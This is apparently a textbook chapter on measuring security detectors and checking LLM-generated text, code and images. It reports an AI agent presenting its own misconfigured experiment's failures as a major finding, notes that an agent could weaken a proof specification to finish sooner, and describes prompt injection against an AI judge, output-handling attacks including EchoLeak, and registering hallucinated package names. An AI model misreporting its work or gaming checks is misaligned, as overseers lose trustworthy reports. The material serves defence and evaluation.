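| Phishing | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Harmless | 499 | 99,301 | 99,800 |
| Total | 689 | 99,311 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of phishing messages that the filter catches, which here is 190 out of 200, or 95%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags, which is 499 out of 99,800, or 0.5%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are phishing, which is 190 out of 689, or 27.6%. Almost three in four quarantined messages are therefore harmless.

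Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, hides this problem. The filter is 99.5% accurate, but a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.8% accurate.

### How the base rate limits precision

Precision is low here because phishing is rare. The share of all messages that are phishing, called the base rate and written π, is only 0.2%. Out of N messages, πN are phishing, and the filter catches recall × πN of them. It also flags FPR × (1 − π)N harmless messages, where FPR is the false-positive rate. Dividing the phishing caught by everything flagged cancels out N:

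precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR)

This is an application of Bayes' theorem, and the same formula gave the precision of membership inference.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies Bayes' theorem to a small computer network that logs a million records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, only about 66% of its alarms are real. With a false alarm on one harmless record in 1,000, that share falls to about 2%. The detection rate affects this share much less. At the lower false-alarm rate, catching 70% of intrusions instead of all of them only reduces the share from 66% to 58%.

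Detection is easier for the company's filter because phishing is 100 times as common in its mail as intrusions are in those records. Even so, the filter's false-positive rate would have to fall from 0.5% to 0.19% for half of its alerts to be correct.

Axelsson expected the problem to persist, because faster computers would log more harmless activity. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a 2026 survey, cites one large operation where about 0.01% of daily alerts related to real attacks.

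### What a different threshold costs

Someone has to review the flagged messages so that genuine mail can reach its recipients. If each review takes five minutes, three possible thresholds compare as follows:

| Threshold | Phishing caught | Phishing missed | Harmless flagged | Precision | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 160 | 40 | 100 | 61.5% | 22 hours |
| 0.5 | 190 | 10 | 499 | 27.6% | 57 hours |
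| 0.2 | 196 | 4 | 1,996 | 8.9% | 183 hours |

At $60 an hour, each review costs $5. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 adds 429 reviews and catches 30 more phishing emails, at about $72 per email. Lowering it again to 0.2 adds 1,503 reviews and catches six more, at about $1,250 per email. The second change is worthwhile only if a delivered phishing email costs the company more than $1,250 on average, or if the six are unusually dangerous. One of them could be the fake supplier's request to the clerk, which scored 0.21.

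*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) likewise treats alert review as a cost-sensitive decision, because a missed attack and an unnecessary investigation do different amounts of harm. The company could also vary its response by score, for example by quarantining mail that scores above 0.5 and adding a warning to mail between 0.2 and 0.5. The clerk would then see the supplier's message with a reason to check it.

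### How tests flatter detectors

Models are usually tested on a random sample of the data that was kept out of training. If the data covers several years, a model can then train on malware from December and be tested on malware from the previous January. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this inflates results, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. It compared results from shuffled data with results from training on apps from 2014 and testing on apps from the next two years. The table gives F1, on a scale from 0 to 1, for DREBIN and another research detector, MaMaDroid.

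| Test | Malware in training and test data | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Time-ordered | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Shuffled | 90% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Time-ordered | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 |

With 10% malware, which is close to the real share for Android, putting the data in time order removed much of the apparent performance. With 90% malware, the same change had little effect. But a program that flagged every app would score 0.95 on a test set with 90% malware, so the high figures in the last row are very weak evidence that a model can distinguish malware from safe apps.

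Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions for a realistic test. All training samples must be older than all test samples. The harmless and malicious samples in each test period must come from the same dates, or the model may learn to recognise an app's age. The test data must also contain a realistic share of malware. Under these conditions, a neural network had the highest average monthly F1 over two years, at 0.64, though DREBIN beat it in the first few months. The best detector may therefore depend on how long a company plans to use it without retraining.

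If a vendor tested the company's filter on an unrealistic mix of equal numbers of phishing and harmless emails, its precision would be 99.5% instead of 27.6%, even with the same recall and false-positive rate.

An extended study by Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), also called *TESSERACT*, used 259,230 Android apps from five years and again found that biased tests inflated results. Drift was less pronounced for Windows programs and PDFs than for Android. Estimates of the malicious share of Android apps ranged from 6% to 16.3%, and Kan and colleagues warn against treating their own 10% figure as universal.

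Duplicates can also inflate results. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, examined ten datasets of programs converted into images for a classifier, mostly to sort malware into families. In the worst case, 50.6% of test images had a copy or near-copy in the training data. After they removed duplicates and retrained on seven of the datasets, accuracy fell by 3.7 to 10.5 percentage points on five and did not change significantly on the other two.

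Two Android apps that differ only in their signing certificate have different file hashes but produce identical images, so comparing hashes doesn't catch these duplicates. In one dataset, 17,317 images were in groups of identical images that had both malware and harmless labels, so no image classifier could have got them all right.

*The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* (2024) distinguishes copies shared between training and test data from copies within the test data. Both can occur in email datasets. If a phisher sends one template to 150 employees, a random split will probably put copies in both training and test data. If all 150 copies are in the test data, the verdict on that one template counts 150 times. Testers should keep each campaign on one side of the split and report results by campaign as well as by message.

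### How quickly detectors go out of date

Concept drift is a change over time in the data, or in how its features relate to the labels, that makes an unchanged model less accurate. Studies from 2026 measured it for Android malware (*Moirae*), Windows malware (*AsmRAG*), phishing links (Fernando and Komninos, *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*), and fraud (*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*).

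| Detector | Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android malware, trained on 2011–2016 | Accuracy | 92.5% on 2017 apps | 61.5% on 2021 apps |
| Windows malware | F1 | 0.948 in June–September 2023 | 0.905 in June–December 2024 |
| Phishing links, trained on 2016 | Recall | 86.3% on 2016 links | 56.9% on 2024 links |
| Phishing links, trained on 2021 | Recall | 78.4% on 2021 links | 68.9% on 2024 links |
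| Fraud, never retrained | F1 | 0.27 in the first period | 0.20 in the fourth |

The rates of decline vary too much to say how long detectors in general stay accurate. Some of the decline may have causes other than age. The two malware papers each present a rival detector, so the researchers had a reason to show older ones getting worse. The phishing links came from four separate datasets, which may differ in more than age. In the fraud study, the share of fraud fell from 3.49% to 3.13% between the second and third periods, which by itself lowers precision.

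A detector can stay accurate over short periods. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) trained a malware detector on 52 weeks of files and tested it on files from the next 12 weeks. It caught 94.48% of the malware at a false-positive rate of 1%.

Joyce and colleagues also collected 6,315 malicious files that about 70 antivirus products had all missed at first. They measured performance with PR AUC, the area under a graph of precision against recall, where 1 is perfect. The detector scored 0.997 on the ordinary test but only 0.57 on these files mixed with harmless ones. Part of this drop comes from the share of malware, which was half in the ordinary test and only 2% in the harder one. But the detector scored 0.90 on malware from families missing from its training data, in a test with an even smaller share of malware, so most of the drop is probably because the 6,315 files were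 hard to detect.

Retraining helps, but it needs fresh labels. In the fraud study, retrained models did better than the original but still got worse from one period to the next. The usual remedy for malware detectors is to have experts regularly label new samples for retraining, which *Trident* (2026) describes as effective but slow and expensive.

### Tests in the laboratory and on real computers

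A detector can also fail on current samples if it is used in a different setting from the one it was tested in. Kaya, Chen and colleagues studied detectors that watch what a program does when it runs, in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024). Researchers normally test these detectors in a sandbox, an isolated computer for running suspicious files, where the detectors catch about 95% of malware at a 1% false-positive rate. Detectors trained in sandboxes caught only about 17% on records from users' real computers. Training on records from real computers raised that to 49%.

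The detectors did worse on real computers than in sandbox tests, partly because programs behave differently in a sandbox. Some malware stops early when it recognises one, so the detectors learned to treat very short records as suspicious, which didn't help outside the sandbox. In the product, the detectors also ran after simpler checks had already dealt with the easy files. Adjusting the sandbox test to account for this lowered recall from 95% to about 60%.

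The company's filter could have the same problem. Suppose a blocklist removes 120 of the day's 200 phishing emails before the filter sees them, and the filter would have caught all 120. It now catches 70 of the remaining 80, so its recall is 87.5%. It still flags 499 harmless messages, so its precision falls to 12.3%. The combined system catches as much phishing as before, but the vendor's figures for the filter alone no longer match its performance.

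### Labels that arrive late or are wrong

These calculations need correct labels, which the company may not have for weeks. Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that antivirus verdicts on a file take about a year to settle. Joyce and colleagues waited at least 90 days before collecting final verdicts, and had every apparently harmless file rescanned at least 30 days after it first appeared. With labels from the first day, their 6,315 hard files would have counted as harmless, and correctly detecting one would have been scored as a false positive.

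A recent test therefore has less reliable labels, and waiting for the labels to settle leaves the test somewhat out of date. A vendor can report early results for last month and corrected results for the same month later. The analyst should also ask about samples that the vendor left out. Pendlebury and colleagues excluded apps that only one to three antivirus products had flagged, about 13% of the collection they drew from. This made their labels more reliable, but probably also removed many of the hard cases.

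People can make labelling mistakes too, and even a low error rate matters when attacks are rare. If reviewers wrongly labelled 0.1% of the company's harmless mail as phishing, they would add about 100 harmless messages to the 200 real phishing emails. A perfect filter would then appear to catch only 200 out of 300, a recall of 67%.

Missed phishing is the hardest to count, because nobody routinely reviews delivered mail. Only 10 of the 99,311 delivered messages are phishing, so a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. A better sample is the messages that scored just below the threshold, plus those that employees reported or another detector flagged. Phishing that none of these checks catches won't be counted, so the estimated recall will probably be too high.

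### What a score of 0.9 means

A model is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that about 90% of messages with a score near 0.9 are phishing. An analyst can check this by grouping messages by score and counting the phishing messages in each group.

A filter can lose its calibration when it is used on mail with a different base rate of phishing. Suppose a vendor calibrated one on data that was half phishing. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1. Only 0.2% of the company's mail is phishing, so the odds before reading a message are 0.002 to 0.998 instead of 1 to 1. Multiplying 9 by 0.002/0.998 gives odds of about 0.018 to 1, so only about 1.8% of messages with that score would be phishing, assuming that the company's phishing and legitimate messages each resemble those in the vendor's data.

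The order of a model's confidence scores can still be useful when their values are wrong. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) separates calibration from whether a model's confidence ranks its likely mistakes correctly, and examines whether that ranking holds as the data changes. If a company sends uncertain cases to analysts and the ranking fails, the analysts review the easy cases while the mistakes go through. A change in the scores can also change how many cases the analysts receive.

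### Alert flooding

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) draws on 115 million network alerts collected from one security operations centre over four years. That is about 79,000 a day, too many for any team to investigate individually by hand. Some alerts are correct but useless, such as a warning about a scan by the company's own testers.

Axelsson suspected that operators would stop taking alarms seriously if half were false. There was no research on this in computer security at the time, so the evidence came from places such as power stations and paper mills. Axelsson also mentioned old advice that burglars should break in during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms.

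An attacker can deliberately overload the analysts. Suppose eight analysts review the company's 689 flagged messages in about seven hours. A phisher then sends 2,000 crude scams, and the filter catches all of them. The queue takes 28 hours to clear, genuine invoices wait in quarantine, and a hurried analyst is more likely to release a phishing email by mistake. Precision rises from 27.6% to 81% because the new alerts are all correct.

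The company should therefore monitor queue length and waiting time as well as precision. Grouping similar messages into one alert would reduce the 2,000 reviews to a few, unless the phisher varied the text enough to defeat the grouping.

### Why ordinary accuracy says little about attacks

Evasion tests need to be reported separately from a detector's ordinary performance, because recall of 95% is an average over the phishing that happened to arrive. An attacker who finds one of the ten messages that got through can send it to every employee, and the filter's recall on that message is zero. Updating a model for drift doesn't necessarily prevent evasion. In *REPLICANT* (2026), regular retraining on newly labelled samples gave a malware detector the best ordinary performance of any method tested, but attacks still succeeded 88% to 98% of the time.

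### When an update blocks genuine mail

Changes meant to improve detection can cause sudden false positives. In February 2026, a new rule for spotting malicious links made Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, quarantine legitimate messages as phishing. According to Microsoft's incident notice, the problem lasted from 5 February until 12 February, when the company confirmed it had released the last of the messages.

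A rule caused that failure, but models can fail in the same way. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails* mentions a machine-learning model that marked mail from Gmail as spam in May 2025. Restoring the old rule or model stops new mistakes, but someone still has to find and release the mail that the faulty version held.

### Evidence to require from a vendor

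- Time-ordered tests. The vendor should train on data up to a stated date, test on later months, and report each month separately. Ask how it removed duplicates, how old the labels were, and which samples it excluded.

- Results at the local base rate. Run the product on the company's own mail for a few weeks without letting it block anything, then calculate precision and daily review time at the threshold the company will use. Ask for the counts behind each percentage. Catching 190 of 200 phishing emails is consistent with a true recall anywhere from about 91% to 97%.

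- Results under attack. These should cover the version on sale, and state what the attacker knew, how many attempts the attacker made, and how much phishing the filter caught before and after. A vendor that has only ordinary test results should let the company run its own attacks.

- A rollback plan. The vendor should try each update on live mail without acting on its verdicts, then introduce it to a small share of mailboxes. The plan should name the false-positive rate that triggers a return to the previous version, who can order it, and how long it takes to release wrongly quarantined mail. Ask the vendor to demonstrate the whole procedure, including the release of held messages, before the company signs the contract.

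## Checking generated text, code and images

Unlike a phishing verdict, a draft reply to a supplier has no single correct version. If ten clerks each wrote one, the company might be happy to send any of them. Someone has to decide what makes a draft acceptable, and reviewers often disagree.

Suppose two reviewers read the same 200 drafts and each accept 165. They both accept 150, both reject 20 and disagree about 30. The share of bad drafts could be from 10% to 25%, depending on how the company settles the disagreements. The reviewers agree on 85% of drafts, but they would agree on about 71% by chance, because both accept most of what they read. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement. Reviewers usually agree more on specific questions, such as whether the draft gives the right amount, than on whether it is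 good.

### Three separate checks

A supplier asks when the company will pay an invoice for $4,200. An analyst should check the assistant's draft in three ways, because a draft can pass any two and fail the other:

- Is it true and fit for use? The draft might give 13 June as the payment date when the contract says 30 June. Somebody has to compare it with the contract.
- Is it safe to pass to another program? The draft might contain web code that a browser would run. Ordinary software can deal with this without knowing anything about invoices.
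- Does it contain something it shouldn't? The draft might mention a competitor's price or repeat a stranger's phone number from the LLM's training data. A search can find known secrets, but only a person who knows the business is likely to notice an unexpected one.

### Checking text against its sources

A hallucination is generated content that is false or unsupported by the model's sources. An LLM picks likely tokens, and a wrong date in the right format can be nearly as likely as the correct one. The sentence reads just as well with the wrong date, so careful proofreading won't find the error.

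A reviewer can break a summary into separate claims and look for the passage in the source that supports each one. In a summary of the supplier's invoice, the claims might be the amount, the date, the account number and who approved the order. The reviewer marks each claim as supported, contradicted or missing from the source. Citations make this faster, but the reviewer still has to open them, because a model can cite a real document that doesn't support the claim.

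Small error rates add up over a whole summary. If each claim is correct 99% of the time and errors are independent, a summary with ten claims is entirely correct 90.4% of the time. At the company's 2,000 requests a day, about 190 summaries would contain at least one error.

A summary can also match its source and still be false. The phisher claims in the email that the supplier has changed banks, so a reviewer who compares the summary only with the email will find it well supported. The correct account number has to come from a record that the sender couldn't write to, such as the supplier register. Software can check whether the number in the summary matches it exactly and reject any mismatch before the clerk sees the summary.

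### Repeated trials

One correct answer doesn't show that the assistant will be right next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that need the same skill but change details such as names, order or layout.

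The researchers collected six answers to every question from each of 18 models. If c of the six answers are correct, the chance that four of them, drawn at random, are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A model that gets five out of six right has a single-try accuracy of 83%, but its chance of four correct answers is only 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a family gives the chance of 16 correct answers.

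| Model | One answer correct | Four answers to the same question correct | All 16 answers in a family correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 differ by less than seven percentage points in single-try accuracy but by more than 29 in the last column. A company that wants to process invoices without review should care more about the last column.

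The figures for GPT-6.2 Astra also show a limit of asking the same question repeatedly. If its errors were independent, it would get all 16 answers right about 70% of the time. It did much better because its errors fell on a few questions, which it usually got wrong every time, so asking one of those again would produce the same wrong answer. Across all the models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall in the last column to questions a model never got right and half to questions it got right only sometimes.

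Changing the question finds more of these errors. Among the 12 best models, in most families of four variants where a model failed at all, it had trouble with only one variant and answered the other three correctly every time. Asking a different model is less reliable than it sounds. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

These rates don't apply directly to office work because the test included only questions that at least one model had failed, and the models had no tools such as a calculator or search. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but nobody tested them on whole families, so the results don't show that people are more consistent than the best models.

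For the mail assistant, testers could write 50 emails with known amounts, dates and account numbers, make four versions of each and request four summaries of every version. If 784 of the 800 summaries (98%) are correct but the 16 errors are spread across eight of the original emails, only 42 of the 50 emails (84%) have no errors in any of their summaries. OWASP AI Exchange notes that an evaluation describes a model's behaviour but doesn't prove it correct, and advises recording the data, threat model, model version and configuration with every result.

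Testers should check the final values rather than rely on the accompanying explanation. Kelly and colleagues found 42 wrong answers in which a model had worked out the correct result step by step and then written a different one. A confident tone is also poor evidence that an answer is correct. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the cases they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. The researchers didn't count how often the models hedged when they were right, so a hedge may not be a useful warning.

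### When one model judges another

Checking 2,000 answers a day by hand is expensive, so many developers use an LLM as the judge. This works best when the judge has reference answers. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare each response with a reference answer. Another model then reviewed the responses marked wrong and flagged only 3% as possibly correct or defensible. That review didn't cover responses marked right, so it doesn't measure how many wrong answers the judge accepted.

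Without an answer key, an AI judge may favour text because it reads like its own output. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that more capable models were no less biased towards their own output and could be more so. Using a more capable model as the judge therefore won't necessarily reduce the bias.

People still have to check the work of the best models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that top Epoch's index of benchmarks, met the standard the group sets for its employees.

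*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a major finding about the models. A fluent report could easily hide this error. The numbers may all have been accurate, so a reviewer would have had to check the set-up to discover that the conclusion was wrong.

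The company can measure its own judge by planting errors. Suppose testers put a wrong amount, date or account number into 40 of 200 summaries, and the judge flags 31 of those 40 and 12 of the 160 correct ones. Its recall is 77.5% and its false-positive rate is 7.5%. Such a judge could help choose which summaries people should read first, but it could not replace those readers. The judge also reads the phisher's text, so the testers should include emails containing instructions to the judge.

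### How often generated code is insecure

Developers can check code more reliably than prose because they can run it. But a program that does what the developer asked can still let an attacker in. Suppose a developer asks an LLM for a web page where clerks can look up a supplier's invoices. A quick trial would show that the page finds the right invoices, but it might not reveal an SQL injection flaw that lets a visitor read every supplier's invoices.

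How often generated code is vulnerable depends heavily on the tasks and the test. For its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*, the security company Veracode gave more than 100 models 80 coding tasks, each of which could be solved securely or insecurely. A static analyser, which examines code without running it, found a security flaw in 45% of the results. In tasks where the code had to prevent cross-site scripting, an attack that gets a browser to run an attacker's script, the models failed 86% of the time.

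*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) set models a stricter test of 392 tasks, each to build the server side of a web application. The researchers ran each program to see whether it worked, then attacked it. The best model at the time produced a working program for 62% of the tasks. The attacks succeeded against around half of each model's working programs.

Neither figure measures how much generated code is insecure overall, because the researchers chose tasks where security mistakes are easy to make. Both studies also tested models that have since been replaced. The method in *BaxBench* is still worth copying. The company could give its current model 30 tasks from its own backlog, run functional tests, attack the programs that pass, and report both the pass rate and the rate of successful attacks.

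### Packages that don't exist

Most programs use packages, pieces of shared code that developers download from public registries. An LLM can recommend a package that doesn't exist. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, generated 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code with 16 models and checked the package names against the registries. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended were invented, compared with 21.7% for open models. The samples included 205,474 different invented names.

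When a model recommends a software package that doesn't exist, trying to install it usually just produces an error. But an attacker can register the invented name first and upload malicious code under it. The next developer who follows the model's advice will then install that code, often with permission to run commands during installation.

The attack depends on a model repeating an invented package name. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each ten more times. The invented name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never for 39%. An attacker can therefore find promising names by asking a model ordinary programming questions and noting which invented names recur. Rates for current models may be lower, but even a rare name is useful to an attacker if many developers receive it.

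Checking that a package exists is not enough, because the attacker may already have created it. The company could instead let developers install packages only from an approved list, and record the hash of each version so that installation fails if someone later replaces the files. Someone has to review requests for new packages, which slows developers down. A coding agent that can install packages without approval needs the same restriction on its account, since it may invent a package name and install that package within seconds.

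### Review, static analysis, tests and proof

On the invoice page, four common checks would find different problems:

| Check | What it could find | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Review by a person or a model | A clerk can open invoices that the clerk has no right to see | Whatever the reviewer doesn't think of |
| Static analysis | The code pastes a visitor's text into a database query | Company rules, such as who may see which invoices |
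| Tests | The page crashes or shows a wrong total on an input somebody tried | Inputs that nobody tried |
| Formal proof | Any breach of a stated rule, for every input the proof covers | Rules that nobody stated, and faults outside the proof's assumptions |

Models have become useful reviewers. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated as high or critical, and 90.6% were valid. That percentage is the precision of the checked findings; recall can't be calculated because nobody knows how many flaws the model missed.

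Models can also help write tests. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes an agent that infers general properties a program should have, then generates many inputs to look for one that violates them. For example, compressing a file and then decompressing it should return the original. The agent found bugs in widely used packages such as NumPy and Pandas. The researchers checked its findings extensively by hand before reporting them, which matters because an agent can misunderstand what a program is meant to do.

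Permission mistakes are among the hardest to find automatically. If a clerk changes the supplier number in the page's address and sees another department's invoices, the program doesn't crash and the database query is valid. This is a logic bug, which means the software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports that such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. The researchers tried four ways of using LLMs to find them, and the simplest worked best.

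### What a formal proof covers

Each test covers only one input, and there are far too many inputs to test them all. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible files of just 16 bytes, which would take about 10²² years to test at a billion per second. A formal proof can cover every input at once. Someone writes a specification, which is an exact statement of what the program must do, and then a proof that the program meets it. A small program called a proof checker verifies every step of the proof.

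Writing such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the work took a few weeks. The team started from existing fuzz tests, which feed random inputs to a program to see if it fails. Claude proved that each of 239 test programs would exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, for any input under 64 MB.

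Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that LLMs are well suited to writing proofs because hallucinations do little harm. The checker rejects an invalid proof, and the model tries again. The difficulty moves to the specification, because a checker can't verify that the specification matches what people wanted. An image decoder that turned every picture upside down would still exit normally, so it would pass the proof unless the original test included an assertion about the picture. Likewise, a proof that the invoice page never crashes would not cover who may open which invoice.

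The guarantee also covers only what the team modelled, which is single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors with a fixed amount of memory, and it relies on a mathematical description of how Linux behaves. It doesn't cover functions that the test programs never call. If the company runs the same library on a different kind of processor, the compiled program is different, and the proof doesn't directly cover it.

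A description of the hardware can be wrong. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how researchers used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system for teaching. They found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the standard RISC-V model, the hardware description their proof relied on. They didn't need to read the agents' proofs, but they were closely involved in designing the specifications and wrote about three times as much text in instructions to the agents as in the paper.

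In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) also kept people in charge of the specifications. Their agents worked on one decoding function in liblzma, a compression library, over 1,595 sessions. An agent that could change the specification might have finished sooner by weakening it. The proofs cover the decoder's source code, under stated assumptions about how other code calls it. They would not have detected the backdoor that an attacker planted in 2024 in release files of the project that includes liblzma, because the malicious code entered when the library was built.

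For the company, proof makes most sense for small components that read files from strangers, such as the library that opens attachments. It isn't much help with an invoice page whose rules change every month. Permission tests and a careful review would be a better use of time there.

### Errors in pictures

The mail assistant also reads scanned invoices, and models make many of their simplest mistakes with images. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The most common causes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Letting Gemini 4 Carbon reason for longer raised its consistent accuracy by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical tasks but by only 3.1 on vision tasks. The study used images only as input, so it doesn't measure how often image generators make mistakes.

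Ordinary software can catch some misread numbers. International bank account numbers (IBANs) include two check digits, and changing any single character makes the check fail. If the assistant reads a 3 as an 8, the payment software can reject the number without knowing the right one. The phisher's account number also passes this check, so the company still needs to compare the number with the supplier register.

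A generated picture needs to be checked against what it is supposed to represent. If an employee asks for a poster showing the way to the fire exits, the result might look attractive but point to a locked door, and only someone with the floor plan would notice. An accurate picture can still be unfit for use. When Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5.1 to design a graphic in the group's style, the model produced one so crowded that it didn't communicate well. But the model produced acceptable basic charts so often that Hong and colleagues removed that task from the evaluation, and Epoch AI now partly automates it.

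Reviewers should also check images for content that is easy to miss at normal size, such as faint text, a QR code that opens a web address, or a recognisable person in the background. An edited photograph's file may still include the location where the original was taken. An SVG file, which describes shapes in text, can also include scripts that a browser may run when someone opens the file directly. Converting it to a pixel format such as PNG removes the scripts.

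### What provenance metadata can show

Provenance metadata is a record of where a file came from. The main open standard is C2PA, which many companies display to users as Content Credentials. A camera or image generator calculates a hash of the picture, puts it in a record with details such as the tool and the edits, and signs the record with a private key. Software that opens the picture recalculates the hash and checks the signature. If both match, the file has not changed since it was signed.

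A valid signature doesn't show that the picture is true. A phisher could photograph a screen that displays a forged invoice, and a camera that supports the standard would give the photo a valid signature. The verifier also has to trust the signer, because the standard can't stop people from signing false statements with their own keys.

Missing credentials are very weak evidence that a photograph is fake. Taking a screenshot removes them, and many websites strip metadata from uploads. Suppose 5% of the genuine photographs that the company receives have credentials, as do 2% of the fakes. A fake is then only 1.03 times as likely as a genuine photograph to lack credentials (0.98 / 0.95), so their absence is no reason to reject a photograph.

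Some developers put a watermark in the pixels of generated images, as Google does with SynthID. The watermark can survive changes that remove metadata, such as moderate compression, and detecting it can help confirm that an image came from a particular company's generator. But a detector finds only the watermarks it was built to recognize, so an image with no detected watermark may still be AI-generated.

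If a supplier sends a photograph with valid credentials to show that goods are damaged, the analyst should treat the credentials as evidence only about the file's history. Checking whether the goods are damaged may require a visit or a second photograph taken on request.

### Following the output into the next program

An LLM's output can also be used to attack the software that receives it. As jinnu92 notes in *LLM05*, an online guide to the OWASP risk list, a response is just a string, but an application may display it in a browser or use it to build a database query, a shell command or a web address. Improper output handling means passing the response on without making it safe for that use. According to OWASP AI Exchange, a company that uses a hosted model is still responsible for making the output safe, because the company's own application handles it.

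Suppose the company adds a web page that shows the assistant's summaries, and a phisher's email gets the assistant to include a fragment of web code in one. If the page inserts the summary without encoding it, the clerk's browser treats the fragment as part of the page and may run it with the clerk's access. Output encoding prevents this by replacing characters that have a special meaning in web code, so "<" becomes "&lt;" and the browser displays the fragment as text.

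The application should encode text at the point of use, because encoding that is safe in a paragraph may not be safe inside a script or a web address. If clerks want bold type and lists, the application can't encode everything and needs a sanitiser that allows a few harmless kinds of formatting and removes the rest. Where the text goes also matters outside browsers. A spreadsheet program may treat a cell that starts with an equals sign as a formula, so a supplier name that the assistant exports could become a calculation.

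The application should check links separately by parsing each address and allowing only ordinary web links to approved domains. Searching for forbidden words is much weaker because an address can be written in many ways. EchoLeak, for example, got past a filter that did not cover one link format. The page should also show the real destination, because the model writes the visible text and can label any address as the supplier's website.

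Database queries are the hardest of the three examples. If a clerk asks for unpaid invoices from O'Neill Ltd and the application pastes the name into a query, the apostrophe alone can break it. A parameterised query fixes this by sending the name separately, but parameters protect only the values. If the LLM writes the whole query, it also determines the query's structure, and a manipulated model could produce valid SQL that retrieves every supplier's bank details.

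A fixed output format can take that decision away from the model. The developers write ten approved queries, and the LLM returns only the name of one and a supplier number:

`{"report": "unpaid_invoices", "supplier_id": 4417}`

The application rejects any other report name and any supplier number that isn't a whole number, then runs its own parameterised query with the clerk's permissions. Clerks can no longer ask questions the developers didn't anticipate. If the company wants to allow those, it should run the model's queries from a read-only account restricted to the tables and rows the clerk may see, and limit how long each query can run.

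Content in a fixed format can still be false. Supplier 4417 might be the wrong company, and an account number field will accept the phisher's number. A free-text field, such as a comment, still needs encoding when a page displays it.

Testers can check all this harmlessly by getting the assistant to return a word with bold formatting codes around it and seeing how the page displays it. If the page shows the codes, encoding works. If the word appears in bold, they need to find out whether the application allows bold on purpose or would accept other code too. They should repeat the test wherever the output goes, including exported files, emails and the administrators' log viewer, since developers often protect the main page and forget the others.

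### Why output handling fell to tenth place

Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth in OWASP's 2026 list. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, attributes the fall to incident records in which prompt injection and data leaks are more prominent, not to developers having solved the problem. That explanation is only partly convincing, because prompt injection would have missed the top ten if the ranking had been based only on incidents.

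Classification may be another reason, as it may be for prompt injection. A database may record an incident that involves several risks under only one of them, and SC Media reports that OWASP stresses how much the risks overlap. A vulnerability database might also list a flaw that lets a script run in a browser as ordinary cross-site scripting, with no mention of an LLM.

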